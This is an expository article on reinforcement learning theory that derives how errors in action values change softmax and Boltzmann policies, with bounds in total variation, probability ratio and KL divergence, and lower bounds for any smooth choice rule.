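# How errors in action values change softmax and Boltzmann policies

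## Softmax policies, inverse temperature and errors in action values

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent improves its decisions by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. Many methods estimate how much reward each available action will bring in the long run and use those estimates to choose an action. A softmax policy chooses at random, giving each action a probability that grows exponentially with its estimated value. Game theorists call this the logit choice rule. In reinforcement learning, "Boltzmann", "Gibbs" and "softmax" exploration all mean the same thing, according to *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (2017). The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the probabilities respond to differences in value.

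Estimates of action values are never exact. An error can change which action the agent takes now, and it can spread to later estimates, because most learning algorithms compute new estimates partly from old ones.

### The decision problem

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s,a) for taking action a in state s, a probability P(s'|s,a) of moving to state s', and a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and strictly below 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away counts for about 0.35. Discounting also keeps total reward finite. If no reward exceeds 1, no discounted sum can exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

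A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The action value Q(s,a) of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action a in state s and then following that policy. The best achievable action values, written Q⋆, satisfy a recursion known as the Bellman equation:

Q⋆(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) · max Q⋆(s',a'),

where the sum runs over next states s' and the maximum over the actions a' available there. In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting as well as possible from the next state on.

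Given a set of action values, the greedy policy always takes an action with the highest one. The softmax policy chooses action a with probability

π(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,b)),

with the sum over all actions b. Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*, collect its elementary properties. At β = 0 every action is equally likely. As β grows without limit the probabilities approach the greedy choice, provided one action is strictly best. (Many authors use the temperature, 1/β, instead.) Adding the same constant to every action value changes nothing, because the extra factor appears in the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so only differences between values matter. With two actions the formula reduces to a logistic curve in the difference: the first action has probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(Q₁ − Q₂))).

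A softmax policy is equivalent to acting greedily on noisy action values. If an agent adds independent random noise to each value, drawn from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side) whose width is proportional to 1/β, and then picks the action with the highest noisy value, its choice probabilities are exactly the softmax probabilities. An error in the action values that is much smaller than this noise therefore has little effect on the agent's choices.

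### A running example

In an example with one state and two actions, the true action values are (1.0, 1.1) and the agent's estimates are (1.1, 1.0). The value error ε, the largest absolute difference between an action's true and estimated values, is 0.1.

The greedy policy should always take the second action, but with the estimated values it always takes the first. An error of 0.1 therefore reverses its behaviour completely. Any error above 0.05, half the gap between the true values, can be enough to swap the order of the actions.

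The softmax policy gives the second action probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.1β)) under the true values and 1/(1 + exp(0.1β)) under the estimates. At β = 0 both probabilities are one half, so the error has no effect. As β rises, the probability under the true values approaches 1 and the probability under the estimates approaches 0. The next section gives the size of this difference.

### How to measure a change

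Judging how much an error matters requires measures of both the error and its effect. The terms below recur throughout, and several examples use the error vector from the two-action case, (0.1, −0.1).

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sup norm | The largest absolute entry of a vector | (0.1, −0.1) has sup norm 0.1 |
| Span | The largest entry minus the smallest | (0.1, −0.1) has span 0.2, while (0.1, 0.1) has span 0 |
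| Lipschitz constant | The smallest L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input | The map from x to 3x has constant 3 |
| Non-expansion | A map with Lipschitz constant at most 1 | The mean of a list: if no entry moves by more than 0.1, neither does the mean |
| Contraction | A map with Lipschitz constant strictly below 1 | The map from x to 0.9x + 1, which leaves only the number 10 unchanged |
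| Total variation distance | The largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any one event; equally, half the sum of the absolute differences | (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5) are 0.2 apart |
| KL divergence | The expected log ratio of two distributions, with the expectation under the first | From (0.7, 0.3) to (0.5, 0.5) it is about 0.082; in the other direction, about 0.087 |

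A Lipschitz constant depends on the norms used to measure input and output. Gao and Pavel use the Euclidean norm, whereas convergence proofs in reinforcement learning mostly use the sup norm. For softmax with β = 1, *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves one bound that covers a family of norms, so the choice matters less. The table includes the span because adding the same constant to every action value does not change a softmax policy. For example, the errors (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1) have the same sup norm, but only the second changes the policy.

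### Three objects called softmax

In this literature, "softmax" refers to at least three substantively different things. The symbols x₁, …, xₙ denote the action values in one state.

The softmax policy gives action i the probability pᵢ = exp(βxᵢ)/Z, where Z = Σ exp(βxⱼ) is the normalising sum. It is a soft version of choosing the best action.

The Boltzmann backup, B = Σ pᵢxᵢ, is the average of the action values xᵢ, weighted by the softmax probabilities pᵢ computed from those same values. It is called a backup because learning algorithms use it to reduce the next state's action values to one number and pass that number back to the previous state.

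The log-sum-exp backup, L = (1/β) log Z, is also a single number. Gao and Pavel warn readers about it in particular, because authors who work on optimisation often call it "the softmax" since it approximates the maximum.

At β = 10, the true values (1.0, 1.1) give a policy of about (0.27, 0.73), a Boltzmann backup of 1.073 and a log-sum-exp backup of 1.131. The maximum, 1.1, lies between the two backups because of an identity involving the policy's entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2019) uses this identity as the first step of its convergence proof. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is 0 when one action has all the probability and reaches its largest value, log n, when all n actions are equally likely.

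Taking logarithms in the definition of the policy gives

log pᵢ = βxᵢ − log Z.

Multiply both sides by −pᵢ and add up over the actions. The left side becomes H. On the right, the first term becomes −βB, and the second becomes log Z because the probabilities sum to 1. Dividing by β gives H/β = −B + L, or

L = B + H/β.

The log-sum-exp backup is the Boltzmann backup plus an entropy bonus. In the numerical example, the entropy is 0.582, so the bonus is 0.058 and the log-sum-exp backup is 1.073 + 0.058 = 1.131.

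The gap to the maximum follows in two steps. A weighted average can't exceed the largest value, so B ≤ max xᵢ. And Z contains the term exp(β max xᵢ) along with other positive terms, so L ≥ max xᵢ. Putting these together,

0 ≤ max xᵢ − B ≤ L − B = H/β ≤ (log n)/β.

With n actions, the Boltzmann backup falls short of the maximum by at most (log n)/β. Log-sum-exp exceeds the maximum by at most the same amount, because the sum Z has n terms, each no larger than exp(β max xᵢ).

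This bound holds for the Boltzmann backup, but it is loose. The entropy equals log n only when all the values are equal, and then B equals the maximum, so the gap is zero. With two actions the gap never exceeds about 0.28/β, while the general bound is 0.69/β. At β = 10, the true values of the running example give a gap of 0.027.

Gao and Pavel also describe an optimisation problem that connects the softmax policy, the Boltzmann backup and the log-sum-exp backup. The problem is to find the probability vector p that maximises the expected value Σ pᵢxᵢ plus 1/β times the entropy of p. The unique solution is the softmax policy. Its expected value is the Boltzmann backup, and the maximum of the objective, including the entropy term, is the log-sum-exp backup. When β is large, the entropy term is small and the solution is nearly greedy.

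### Generalised value iteration

The Bellman equation describes Q⋆ without saying how to find it. Value iteration is the classic method: start with any table of action values, put it into the right-hand side of the equation, take the result as the new table, and repeat. Littman and Szepesvári (1996), in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, asked what happens when some other summary of the next state's action values takes the place of the maximum. Writing ⊗ for that summary, the backup operator, the update becomes

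Q(s,a) ← R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) · ⊗ Q(s',·).

They wanted the scheme to cover many kinds of problem. It covers two-player games in which the players alternate turns if the backup is the minimum in some states and the maximum in others, and it covers agents that must keep exploring forever if the backup is the best average over a restricted set of policies. They also allowed a different summary over next states to replace the expectation, so that the scheme includes agents that plan for the worst outcome. *Generalized Markov Decision Processes* (Szepesvári and Littman, 1996) is a longer report that develops the dynamic-programming side of the same model.

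All of this depends on the backup being a non-expansion in the sup norm, meaning that if no action value changes by more than d, the backup's summary of those values doesn't change by more than d either. The maximum is a non-expansion because if every entry of one list is at most d above the matching entry of another, then the first list's largest entry is at most d above the second's, and the same holds with the lists swapped. Littman and Szepesvári also list the minimum, the median, the mean and any average with fixed weights as examples.

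When the update is applied once to two tables, Q and Q', whose largest difference is d, the rewards cancel because they are the same in both. Each entry of the updated tables then differs by γ times an average, over next states, of the difference between the two summaries. Each of those differences is at most d, so the updated tables differ by at most γd. The update is therefore a contraction with constant γ. The shrinkage comes from the discount, because the backup alone is only guaranteed not to increase the largest difference.

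By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the update has exactly one fixed point, meaning a table that it leaves unchanged, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting table. Two different fixed points can't exist, because the update would have to shrink the distance between them by a factor of γ while leaving both unchanged. A fixed point must exist because each step of the iteration is at most γ times as long as the previous one, so the steps have a finite total length and the tables converge to a limit. The distance to this limit falls by at least a factor of γ per round. With γ = 0.9, 22 rounds cut the initial error to less than a tenth.

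Non-expansion is sufficient for this argument but not necessary. A backup with a Lipschitz constant K above 1 still yields a contraction if γK is below 1, and an iteration can converge on a particular problem without any such guarantee. Littman and Szepesvári list the Boltzmann backup among the operators that are not non-expansions. Its weights change when the values change, and a later section gives a case in which it enlarges errors.

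### Smooth policies and convergent backups

Showing that a policy changes smoothly with its action values does not show that those values converge, or vice versa.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025), a theoretical paper prompted by unstable behaviour in language models trained by reinforcement learning, considers what happens when the reward function changes slightly. The optimal action values also change only slightly. If the rewards change by at most ε, the Bellman equation implies that the optimal values change by at most ε plus γ times their own largest change, and therefore by at most ε/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9, a reward error of 0.01 can move the action values by at most 0.1.

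The greedy policy, by contrast, can change abruptly when action values change only slightly. Xu starts from a state in which two actions tie for best, adds δ to the value of one of them, and solves the Bellman equation for the reward function that makes the altered values optimal. This reward function differs from the original by at most (1+γ)δ, which can be arbitrarily small, yet a greedy policy that used to pick the other action must now switch. Splitting the probability evenly among tied actions doesn't prevent this jump. If m actions tie, breaking the tie in favor of one of them moves the evenly split policy by (m−1)/m in total variation distance, which is at least 1/2.

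The running example has the same structure. Swapping the action values from (1.0, 1.1) to (1.1, 1.0) leaves the maximum at 1.1, so value iteration still backs up the correct value even though the greedy action is wrong. A softmax policy, by contrast, varies smoothly with the action values, but this smoothness does not guarantee that repeated Boltzmann backups will converge to a stable set of values.

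Designers can choose the rule for updating values and the rule for selecting actions independently. Q-learning, which updates its estimates from experience using the maximum action value, can select actions with a softmax policy. Pan and colleagues' algorithm backs up values with Boltzmann weights but acts greedily, apart from a fraction of random moves.

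## Proofs of how far a value error can move the action probabilities

A state has action values x₁, …, xₙ and softmax probabilities π₁, …, πₙ. An error vector e, with value error ε, changes each value to xᵢ + eᵢ and each probability to πᵢ′. The bounds below apply to each state separately and limit the distance between π and π′ in terms of β and ε.

### The derivative of the policy

For very small errors, calculus gives the answer. The previous section used the identity log πᵢ = βxᵢ − log Z. The derivative of log Z with respect to xⱼ is βπⱼ, so

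∂πᵢ/∂xⱼ = βπᵢ(1 − πᵢ) when i = j, and −βπᵢπⱼ otherwise.

Raising one action's value raises its own probability and takes probability from every other action, in proportion to what that action already has. The full table of derivatives, with one row per probability and one column per value, is the Jacobian matrix

J = β(diag(π) − ππᵀ).

Here diag(π) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ππᵀ has the entry πᵢπⱼ in row i and column j.

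Multiplying J by a small error e shows that πᵢ changes by about βπᵢ(eᵢ − ē), where ē = Σ πⱼeⱼ is the average error under the policy. An action gains probability if its error is above this average and loses it if its error is below.

Multiplying each change in probability by that action's error and adding up gives

eᵀJe = β(Σ πᵢeᵢ² − ē²).

The term in brackets is the variance of the error when the policy draws the action. Gao and Pavel use this expression to bound the sensitivity of softmax. A variance can't be negative, so small errors shift probability, on balance, towards actions whose values are too high. Gao and Pavel prove that Σ (πᵢ′ − πᵢ)eᵢ is never negative, so the same is true for errors of any size.

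A policy will hardly respond to value errors when the variance is close to zero. This happens when one action has nearly all the probability, because almost every sampled action then has the same error. The variance is largest, at ε², when two actions have probability 1/2 each and their errors are ε and −ε.

### A Lipschitz constant of β/2 in every norm

A large error can be treated as a series of small ones by moving the values along a straight line from x to x + e. The total change in the policy is the accumulated effect of J along this line, so its size is at most the size of e times the largest factor by which J stretches a vector at any point. Nair calculates this factor for all ℓp norms. The ℓp norm of a vector v is (Σ |vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), which is the sum of absolute entries when p = 1 and the Euclidean length when p = 2. The sup norm is the case p = ∞.

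In the sup norm, the greatest stretch of a matrix is its largest row sum, with every entry taken as positive. (The worst input has entries of +1 and −1 whose signs match that row.) For row i of J this sum is

βπᵢ(1 − πᵢ) + βπᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ πⱼ = 2βπᵢ(1 − πᵢ).

The product πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) is at most 1/4, with equality at πᵢ = 1/2, so no absolute row sum of J exceeds β/2. The ℓ1 operator norm of J is its largest absolute column sum, which is also at most β/2 because J is symmetric.

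An interpolation inequality covers the norms in between. If R is a matrix's largest row sum and C its largest column sum, then its greatest stretch in the ℓp norm is at most C^(1/p) · R^(1−1/p). This is a special case of the Riesz–Thorin theorem, but Nair proves it directly. Each output entry is a weighted sum of the inputs, and Hölder's inequality bounds its p-th power by R^(p−1) times the weighted sum of the inputs' p-th powers. Adding these bounds over the rows collects the weights into column sums, which contributes the factor C. Since both R and C are at most β/2 for the softmax Jacobian,

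‖π′ − π‖ₚ ≤ (β/2)‖e‖ₚ for every p ≥ 1.

For the Euclidean norm alone, the variance gives a shorter proof. The quantity eᵀJe is β times the variance of e under the policy, and a variance is at most a quarter of the squared span. The squared span of e is at most 2‖e‖₂², because (a − b)² never exceeds 2(a² + b²). So eᵀJe is at most (β/2)‖e‖₂². Because J is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, it follows that ‖Je‖₂ is at most (β/2)‖e‖₂.

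No smaller constant works in any of these norms. In the ℓ1 norm and the sup norm, the largest factor by which J stretches a vector is exactly β/2 whenever one action has probability 1/2, regardless of how the remaining probability is divided. One action has probability 1/2, for example, when its value is (1/β) log(n−1) and all the other actions have value 0.

For p strictly between 1 and ∞, and with more than two actions, the ratio of the policy change to the value error can approach β/2 but never equal it. Equality would require two actions with probability 1/2 each and zero for all the others, and softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero. Nair gives an example with β = 1 and ten actions, two with value 0 and eight with value −20. Perturbing these values by 0.0001 in the worst direction moves the policy by 0.49999995 times the perturbation.

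### Earlier values of the constant

Gao and Pavel proved a constant of β for the Euclidean norm. They start from the variance, drop the term ē², and replace each πᵢ with its upper limit of 1. Both steps are valid, but they can't both be tight, because the variance is zero when one action has probability 1. The resulting bound is correct but twice as large as necessary. Nair lists nine papers, including Gao and Pavel's, that take the constant to be 1 at β = 1.

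Two other groups arrived at 1/2 for the Euclidean norm at about the same time. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan derived it in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) while correcting a value of 1 in an earlier paper. Yudin and colleagues proved in 2025 that 1/2 is an upper bound, but according to Nair, their argument that the bound is tight relied on the policy (1/2, 1/2, 0, …, 0), which softmax cannot produce.

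Nair also corrects a 2022 paper on robust transformers by Xiaojun Xu and colleagues, which gave the constant too low, as 1/4. This is a more serious mistake than a value of 1, since a guarantee built on it would be false. Two tied actions at β = 1 give a counterexample. Errors of 0.01 and −0.01 in their values create a gap of 0.02 and move the first action's probability from 0.5 to 0.505. The change of 0.005 is half the error, while a constant of 1/4 would allow only 0.0025.

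Luo and colleagues correctly list 1/4 as the maximum slope of the logistic curve, which gives the first action's probability as a function of the gap between two values. But opposite errors of size ε in the two values change the gap by 2ε.

### From the largest value error to total variation

Nair's theorem measures the value error and the resulting change in action probabilities in the same norm. With the sup norm, it limits the change in any single action's probability to βε/2, but small changes across many actions can add up. Suppose that 100 actions are tied, and that errors raise 50 of the values by ε and lower the other 50 by ε, with βε = 0.1. Each probability changes by only about 0.001, but the 50 actions with raised values gain about 0.05 in total, which is the total variation distance between the two policies.

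Adding up n single-action limits and halving the result bounds total variation by nβε/4, which for 100 actions is 50 times too large. Gao and Pavel used a similarly loose bound in their work on learning in games. Because they converted their Euclidean bound to the sup norm, they could conclude that softmax is a contraction only when β√n is below 1. Under Nair's theorem, any β below 2 is enough, whatever the number of actions.

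To avoid the factor n, look at sets of actions directly. Let A be any set of actions and P its total probability. Adding the changes βπᵢ(eᵢ − ē) over the actions in A gives

change in P ≈ βP(1 − P)(e_A − e_rest),

where e_A is the policy's average error within A and e_rest is its average error over the remaining actions. The two averages differ by at most 2ε, and P(1 − P) is at most 1/4. The change is therefore at most βε/2, and following the line from x to x + e extends this to errors of any size. The total variation distance is at most βε/2 for any number of actions. (Nair's row sum is the case where A contains a single action.)

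### The exact worst case

The linear bound exceeds 1 when βε > 2, which makes it uninformative because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. The exact worst case is tanh(βε/2), where tanh y = (exp(y) − exp(−y))/(exp(y) + exp(−y)) is the hyperbolic tangent. This function is close to y when y is small and approaches 1 as y grows.

To prove this, we find the error that most raises the probability P of a fixed set of actions A. The odds of A, P/(1 − P), equal the sum of exp(βxᵢ) over A divided by the same sum over the remaining actions. An error of at most ε in each value multiplies the numerator by at most exp(βε) and the denominator by at least exp(−βε). The odds therefore grow by a factor of at most r = exp(2βε), and they grow by exactly r when every value in A rises by ε and every other value falls by ε.

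It remains to find the starting probability at which this factor matters most. Multiplying the odds by r raises P by

P(1 − P)(r − 1) / (1 + P(r − 1)).

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the increase is largest at P = 1/(1 + √r), where the new probability is √r/(1 + √r). These two probabilities are equally far from 1/2, on opposite sides. Their difference is (√r − 1)/(√r + 1), which equals tanh(βε/2) because √r = exp(βε). When A loses probability, the remaining actions gain the same amount, so the same limit applies to losses.

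Cohen and Fausti (2023), in *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures*, prove a more general bound that applies to any two probability distributions. It uses the Hilbert metric H, which is the largest log ratio between the two distributions minus the smallest. Total variation, as defined here, is at most tanh(H/4), and some pairs of distributions reach this limit. For two softmax policies, the log ratio of action i is βeᵢ plus a constant, so H is β times the span of the error. The span is at most 2ε, which gives tanh(βε/2) again.

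Cohen and Fausti's proof is geometric. The distributions within a given Hilbert distance of a starting distribution form a polytope, which is a hexagon when there are three outcomes. Each corner comes from multiplying the weights of one subset of outcomes by a common factor, and the point farthest from the start must be a corner. They then extend the result beyond finite sets of outcomes, so it also covers agents that choose from a continuous range of actions, such as steering angles.

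The running example is a worst case at every β. Under the true values (1.0, 1.1), the first action has probability 1/(1 + exp(0.1β)), which is the worst starting probability when ε = 0.1. The errors raise that action's value by 0.1 and lower the other's by 0.1. The first action's probability rises by 0.05 at β = 1, by 0.46 at β = 10 and by 0.9999 at β = 100.

### A bound on the ratio of probabilities

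Total variation says little about rare actions. If βε = 1, the limit is tanh(1/2), or about 0.46, which on its face would allow an action with probability 0.001 to rise to 0.46. A bound on ratios rules this out. From the definition of the policy,

πᵢ′/πᵢ = exp(βeᵢ) · Z/Z′.

The quotient Z′/Z equals Σ πⱼexp(βeⱼ), an average of numbers between exp(−βε) and exp(βε), so it lies in that range, as does the first factor, exp(βeᵢ). Each probability therefore changes by a factor between exp(−2βε) and exp(2βε). With βε = 1, the rare action can rise to 0.0074 at most. If one action's value rises by ε and all the others fall by ε, that action's probability grows by a factor that approaches exp(2βε) as its original probability approaches zero.

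Researchers in differential privacy rely on the same bound. Differential privacy is a standard for publishing results computed from personal data. It requires that changing one person's record alter the probability of any result by no more than a set factor. One way to meet the standard is the exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar introduced in 2007. It scores every possible result and samples one with a softmax rule.

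*Concentration Bounds for High Sensitivity Functions Through Differential Privacy* (2017) states that if changing one record can change any score by at most d, then choosing a result with probability proportional to exp(b · score/(2d)) keeps the ratio of each result's new probability to its old one between exp(−b) and exp(b). This is a softmax policy with β = b/(2d) and a value error of at most ε = d, so b equals the 2βε in the derivation above.

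In privacy work, researchers first choose the largest factor by which a probability may change, then calculate β from it. The designer of an agent could do the same. For example, if the action values are accurate to within 0.1 and no probability may more than double or halve, then exp(0.2β) must be at most 2, so β can be at most about 3.5.

### A bound on KL divergence

Substituting the ratio from above into the definition of KL divergence gives

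KL(π‖π′) = log Σ πᵢexp(βeᵢ) − Σ πᵢβeᵢ.

Hoeffding's lemma bounds exactly this kind of expression. For a random quantity Y confined to an interval of length η, it states that the log of the average of exp(Y) exceeds the average of Y by at most η²/8. Here Y = βeᵢ and η is at most 2βε, so

KL(π‖π′) ≤ (2βε)²/8 = β²ε²/2.

The lemma follows from the variance argument at the start of this section. Let g(t) = log Σ πᵢexp(tβeᵢ). Then g(0) = 0, and g′(0) is the average of βeᵢ. The second derivative g″(t) is the variance of βeᵢ under the softmax policy for the values x + te. A variance is at most a quarter of the squared range, so g″(t) ≤ η²/4, and integrating this bound twice from 0 to 1 gives η²/8. π and π′ are interchangeable, so the bound holds in both directions. Pinsker's inequality, by which total variation is at most √(KL/2), then gives βε/2 again.

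Much of the work on this bound also comes from differential privacy. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) shows that if a change of data multiplies every probability by a factor between exp(−b) and exp(b), the KL divergence is at most about b²/2 for small b. With b = 2βε that gives 2β²ε², four times the bound above. It is larger because the argument lets the log ratios range from −b to b, an interval of length 2b. Under a softmax rule, the log ratios fit in an interval of length b, though its location varies. *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition* (2019) defines this narrower property and shows that the exponential mechanism has it. *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity* (2019) applies Hoeffding's lemma to the shorter interval.

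The bound β²ε²/2 is accurate for small βε and loose for large. Harrison and Manurangsi (2025), in *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms*, find the exact worst case when the log ratios span η:

η/(exp(η) − 1) + log((exp(η) − 1)/η) − 1.

For small η this is close to η²/8, and for large η it grows slightly more slowly than η. Two actions are enough to reach it. At β = 10 and ε = 0.1, the worst case raises one action's probability from about 0.21 to 0.66, and the divergence from the new policy to the old one is 0.474. The running example, which moves a probability from 0.27 to 0.73, gives a divergence of 0.462.

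| With ε = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, linear bound βε/2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Total variation, exact worst case | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.9999 |
| Total variation in the running example | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.9999 |
| Largest ratio, bound exp(2βε) | 1.22 | 7.39 | 4.9 × 10⁸ |
| Largest ratio in the running example | 1.11 | 2.72 | about 22,000 |
| KL divergence, bound β²ε²/2 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 50 |
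| KL divergence, exact worst case | 0.005 | 0.474 | 16.0 |
| KL divergence in the running example | 0.005 | 0.462 | 10.0 |

### Span, scale and base distributions

These proofs use the value error ε only to bound the span of the error by 2ε. If the span s is known, s/2 can replace ε in every bound. Total variation is then at most tanh(βs/4), each probability changes by a factor between exp(−βs) and exp(βs), and KL divergence is at most β²s²/8.

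A bound based on the span of the errors can be much tighter than one based on the value error. Suppose that every estimate in a state is too high, by amounts between 5.0 and 5.2. The value error is 5.2, so at β = 1 the change in the action probabilities is at most tanh(2.6), or about 0.99. The span is only 0.2, which lowers the limit to tanh(0.05), or about 0.05.

If all the errors have the same sign, they lie between 0 and ε or between −ε and 0, so their span is at most ε and the total variation bound tightens to tanh(βε/4). *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition* contains the same refinement, halving the range of the log ratio when the scores are monotonic in the data.

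The error and β also appear only as a product. Multiplying all rewards by 100, as when counting in cents instead of dollars, multiplies the action values and their errors by 100. At β = 1, the running example would then have values of 100 and 110 and an error of 10, and the policy would change by 0.9999 instead of 0.05. Dividing β by 100 restores the original policy exactly. A value of β therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing the scale of the action values, which depends on the discount factor as well as the rewards. For example, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the limit on action values tenfold.

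Some agents start from a fixed base distribution μ and choose action a with probability proportional to μ(a)exp(βQ(s,a)). This policy maximises expected value minus 1/β times the KL divergence from the policy to μ. The same proofs apply, because multiplying by μ(a) is equivalent to adding (log μ(a))/β to the action's value. This term is the same for the true and estimated values, so it cancels out of the error. An action with μ(a) = 0 is never chosen under either set of values, so its error has no effect.

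### Near-ties and the action gap

The bounds so far hold for any action values. For particular values, the policy may be much less sensitive. Take two actions whose true values differ by δ, the action gap, and let p = 1/(1 + exp(−βδ)) be the probability of the better one. The most harmful small error lowers the better action's value by ε and raises the other's by ε. It narrows the gap by 2ε and reduces p by about

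2βp(1 − p)ε.

At an exact tie, p = 1/2 and the change is βε/2, so sensitivity grows in proportion to β. When the gap δ is positive, raising β also shrinks p(1 − p), roughly as exp(−βδ) once the policy is nearly greedy. The product βp(1 − p) therefore peaks at β ≈ 1.54/δ, where βδ · tanh(βδ/2) = 1, and then falls towards zero. At the peak, the better action has probability 0.82 and the change is about 0.45ε/δ.

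For a gap of 0.1, the multiplier peaks at β ≈ 15, where a small error moves the policy by 4.5 times the size of the error. At β = 100 the multiplier is 0.009, whereas the global constant β/2 allows 50.

These multipliers hold only for errors much smaller than the gap. At β = 100, an error of 0.001 barely changes the policy in the running example, but the error of 0.1 reverses it. In general, for two actions, changing the gap from δ to δ − 2ε reduces the better action's probability from 1/(1 + exp(−βδ)) to 1/(1 + exp(−β(δ − 2ε))). The table shows this reduction for an error of 0.1.

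| β | Gap 0.1 | Gap 0.2 | Gap 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.041 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.0003 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.50 | below 10⁻³⁴ |

If ε is less than half the gap δ, the better action stays ahead and the change is smaller than exp(−β(δ − 2ε)), which shrinks toward 0 as β grows. If ε is more than half the gap, the order of the actions reverses and the change approaches 1 as β grows. The change is largest when the gap equals ε, because the error then moves the gap from ε to −ε, with a tie at the midpoint.

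With more than two actions, the effect of a small error depends on how evenly the policy's probability can be split between two groups of actions. The largest possible change is 2βε times the largest value of P(1 − P) over all sets of actions, where P is the set's total probability. This largest value is about 0.01 when a single action has probability 0.99. It is about 1/4 when two good actions each have probability near 1/2, however poor the remaining actions are. It is also 1/4 when 100 actions are tied, each with probability 0.01.

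A designer who knows the action gap in every state could therefore justify a much larger β than one who relies on the global bound tanh(βε/2). But the gap usually has to be estimated from the same values that contain the error. The estimated gap can differ from the true one by up to 2ε, so the better action is certain only when the estimated gap exceeds 2ε. The global bound applies in the remaining states.

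## Proofs of what any smooth choice rule must give up

Softmax limits the effect of value errors, but it sometimes takes a worse action even when the values are exact. Another rule might respond less to errors, choose better actions, or both. The proofs below show limits on what any rule can achieve. In this section, δ is the loss a rule may incur, and g is the gap between two action values.

### Why a continuous rule must mix near ties

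The greedy policy jumps at a tie, as Xu's example showed. A rule that always picks the better of two actions gives the first action probability 1 at values (g, 0) and probability 0 at (0, g), however small the positive gap g is, so the rule cannot be continuous.

A continuous rule therefore has to change its choice gradually as the values go from (g, 0) to (0, g), and near the tie it sometimes takes the worse action. This loses little value, because the two actions are nearly equally good there. Spreading the change over a wider range of gaps makes the rule smoother, but the rule then sometimes takes the worse action when the gap is larger, which loses more.

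### A lower bound for two actions

A rule's expected loss is the highest action value minus the expected value of the action it picks. Suppose this loss never exceeds δ, and let p be the probability that the rule picks the first action.

At (g, 0), the loss is g(1 − p), so p is at least 1 − δ/g. At (0, g), the loss is gp, so p is at most δ/g. Moving from one pair to the other changes each value by g and changes p by at least 1 − 2δ/g. The Lipschitz constant from the sup norm to total variation is therefore at least

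(1 − 2δ/g)/g.

This expression is largest at g = 4δ, where it equals 1/(8δ). With δ = 0.1, for example, no rule can have a constant below 1.25.

A simple rule reaches this bound by choosing the first action with probability 1/2 + (x₁ − x₂)/(16δ), cut off at 0 and 1. Its loss at gap g is g(1/2 − g/(16δ)), which peaks at δ when g = 4δ.

Softmax's loss at gap g is g/(1 + exp(βg)), which never exceeds 0.278/β. To keep the loss within a tolerance of δ at every gap, β must therefore be at least 0.278/δ. At that smallest β, the constant β/2 from the previous section is 0.139/δ, about 11% above the minimum of 0.125/δ.

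### Many actions and ratios of probabilities

Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues (2020) study the same trade-off for any number of options in *Optimal Approximation*. They call a rule δ-approximate if its expected loss never exceeds δ. A stronger property, worst-case δ-approximation, requires that the rule never pick an option more than δ below the best.

They measure changes in the probabilities with ℓp norms and with Rényi divergence, a family of measures indexed by an order. Order 1 is KL divergence, and order infinity is the logarithm of the largest ratio between any option's two probabilities.

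For n actions, softmax with β = (log n)/δ is δ-approximate. By the ratio bound exp(2βε), its Lipschitz constant for Rényi divergence is 2β, which equals 2(log n)/δ. Epasto and colleagues prove that every δ-approximate rule with at least four actions has a Lipschitz constant above (log n − 2)/(4δ), so softmax is optimal up to a constant factor.

The proof compares two sets of values. We can assume the rule treats all actions alike, because averaging it over all relabellings of the actions makes it do so without harming its loss or its smoothness. When all n values are equal, such a rule gives each action probability 1/n. If one value then rises by 2δ and its action gets probability q, the loss is 2δ(1 − q), so keeping the loss to at most δ requires q to be at least 1/2. Because that action's probability has risen from 1/n to at least 1/2, the KL divergence from the new policy to the old one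 is at least (log n)/2 − 1. Dividing by the value change of 2δ gives the bound.

The theorem is informative mainly when the number of actions, n, is large. With seven or fewer actions, the lower bound is negative and rules nothing out. As n grows, softmax's guaranteed constant approaches eight times the lower bound.

Softmax's expected loss can still be reduced by a constant factor. *Permute-and-Flip* (2020) introduces a rule that goes through the actions in random order and accepts each with probability exp(β(xᵢ − max xⱼ)), stopping at the first it accepts. At the same β, this rule has the same bound on probability ratios as softmax. According to *Differentially Private Multi-objective Selection* (2024), its expected loss is never higher than softmax's and can be as little as half. The rule is equivalent to adding exponentially distributed noise to each value and choosing the action with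 the highest result, while softmax is equivalent to doing this with Gumbel noise.

### Why ratio bounds exclude a worst-case guarantee

No rule can both be δ-approximate in the worst case and have a finite Lipschitz constant for Rényi divergence. Epasto and colleagues prove this with the value vectors (2δ, 0, …, 0) and (0, 2δ, 0, …, 0). The worst-case guarantee forces the rule to pick the first action with certainty for the first vector and the second action with certainty for the second vector. The first action's probability therefore falls from 1 to 0 between the two vectors, which makes the divergence infinite even though no value changes by more than 2δ.

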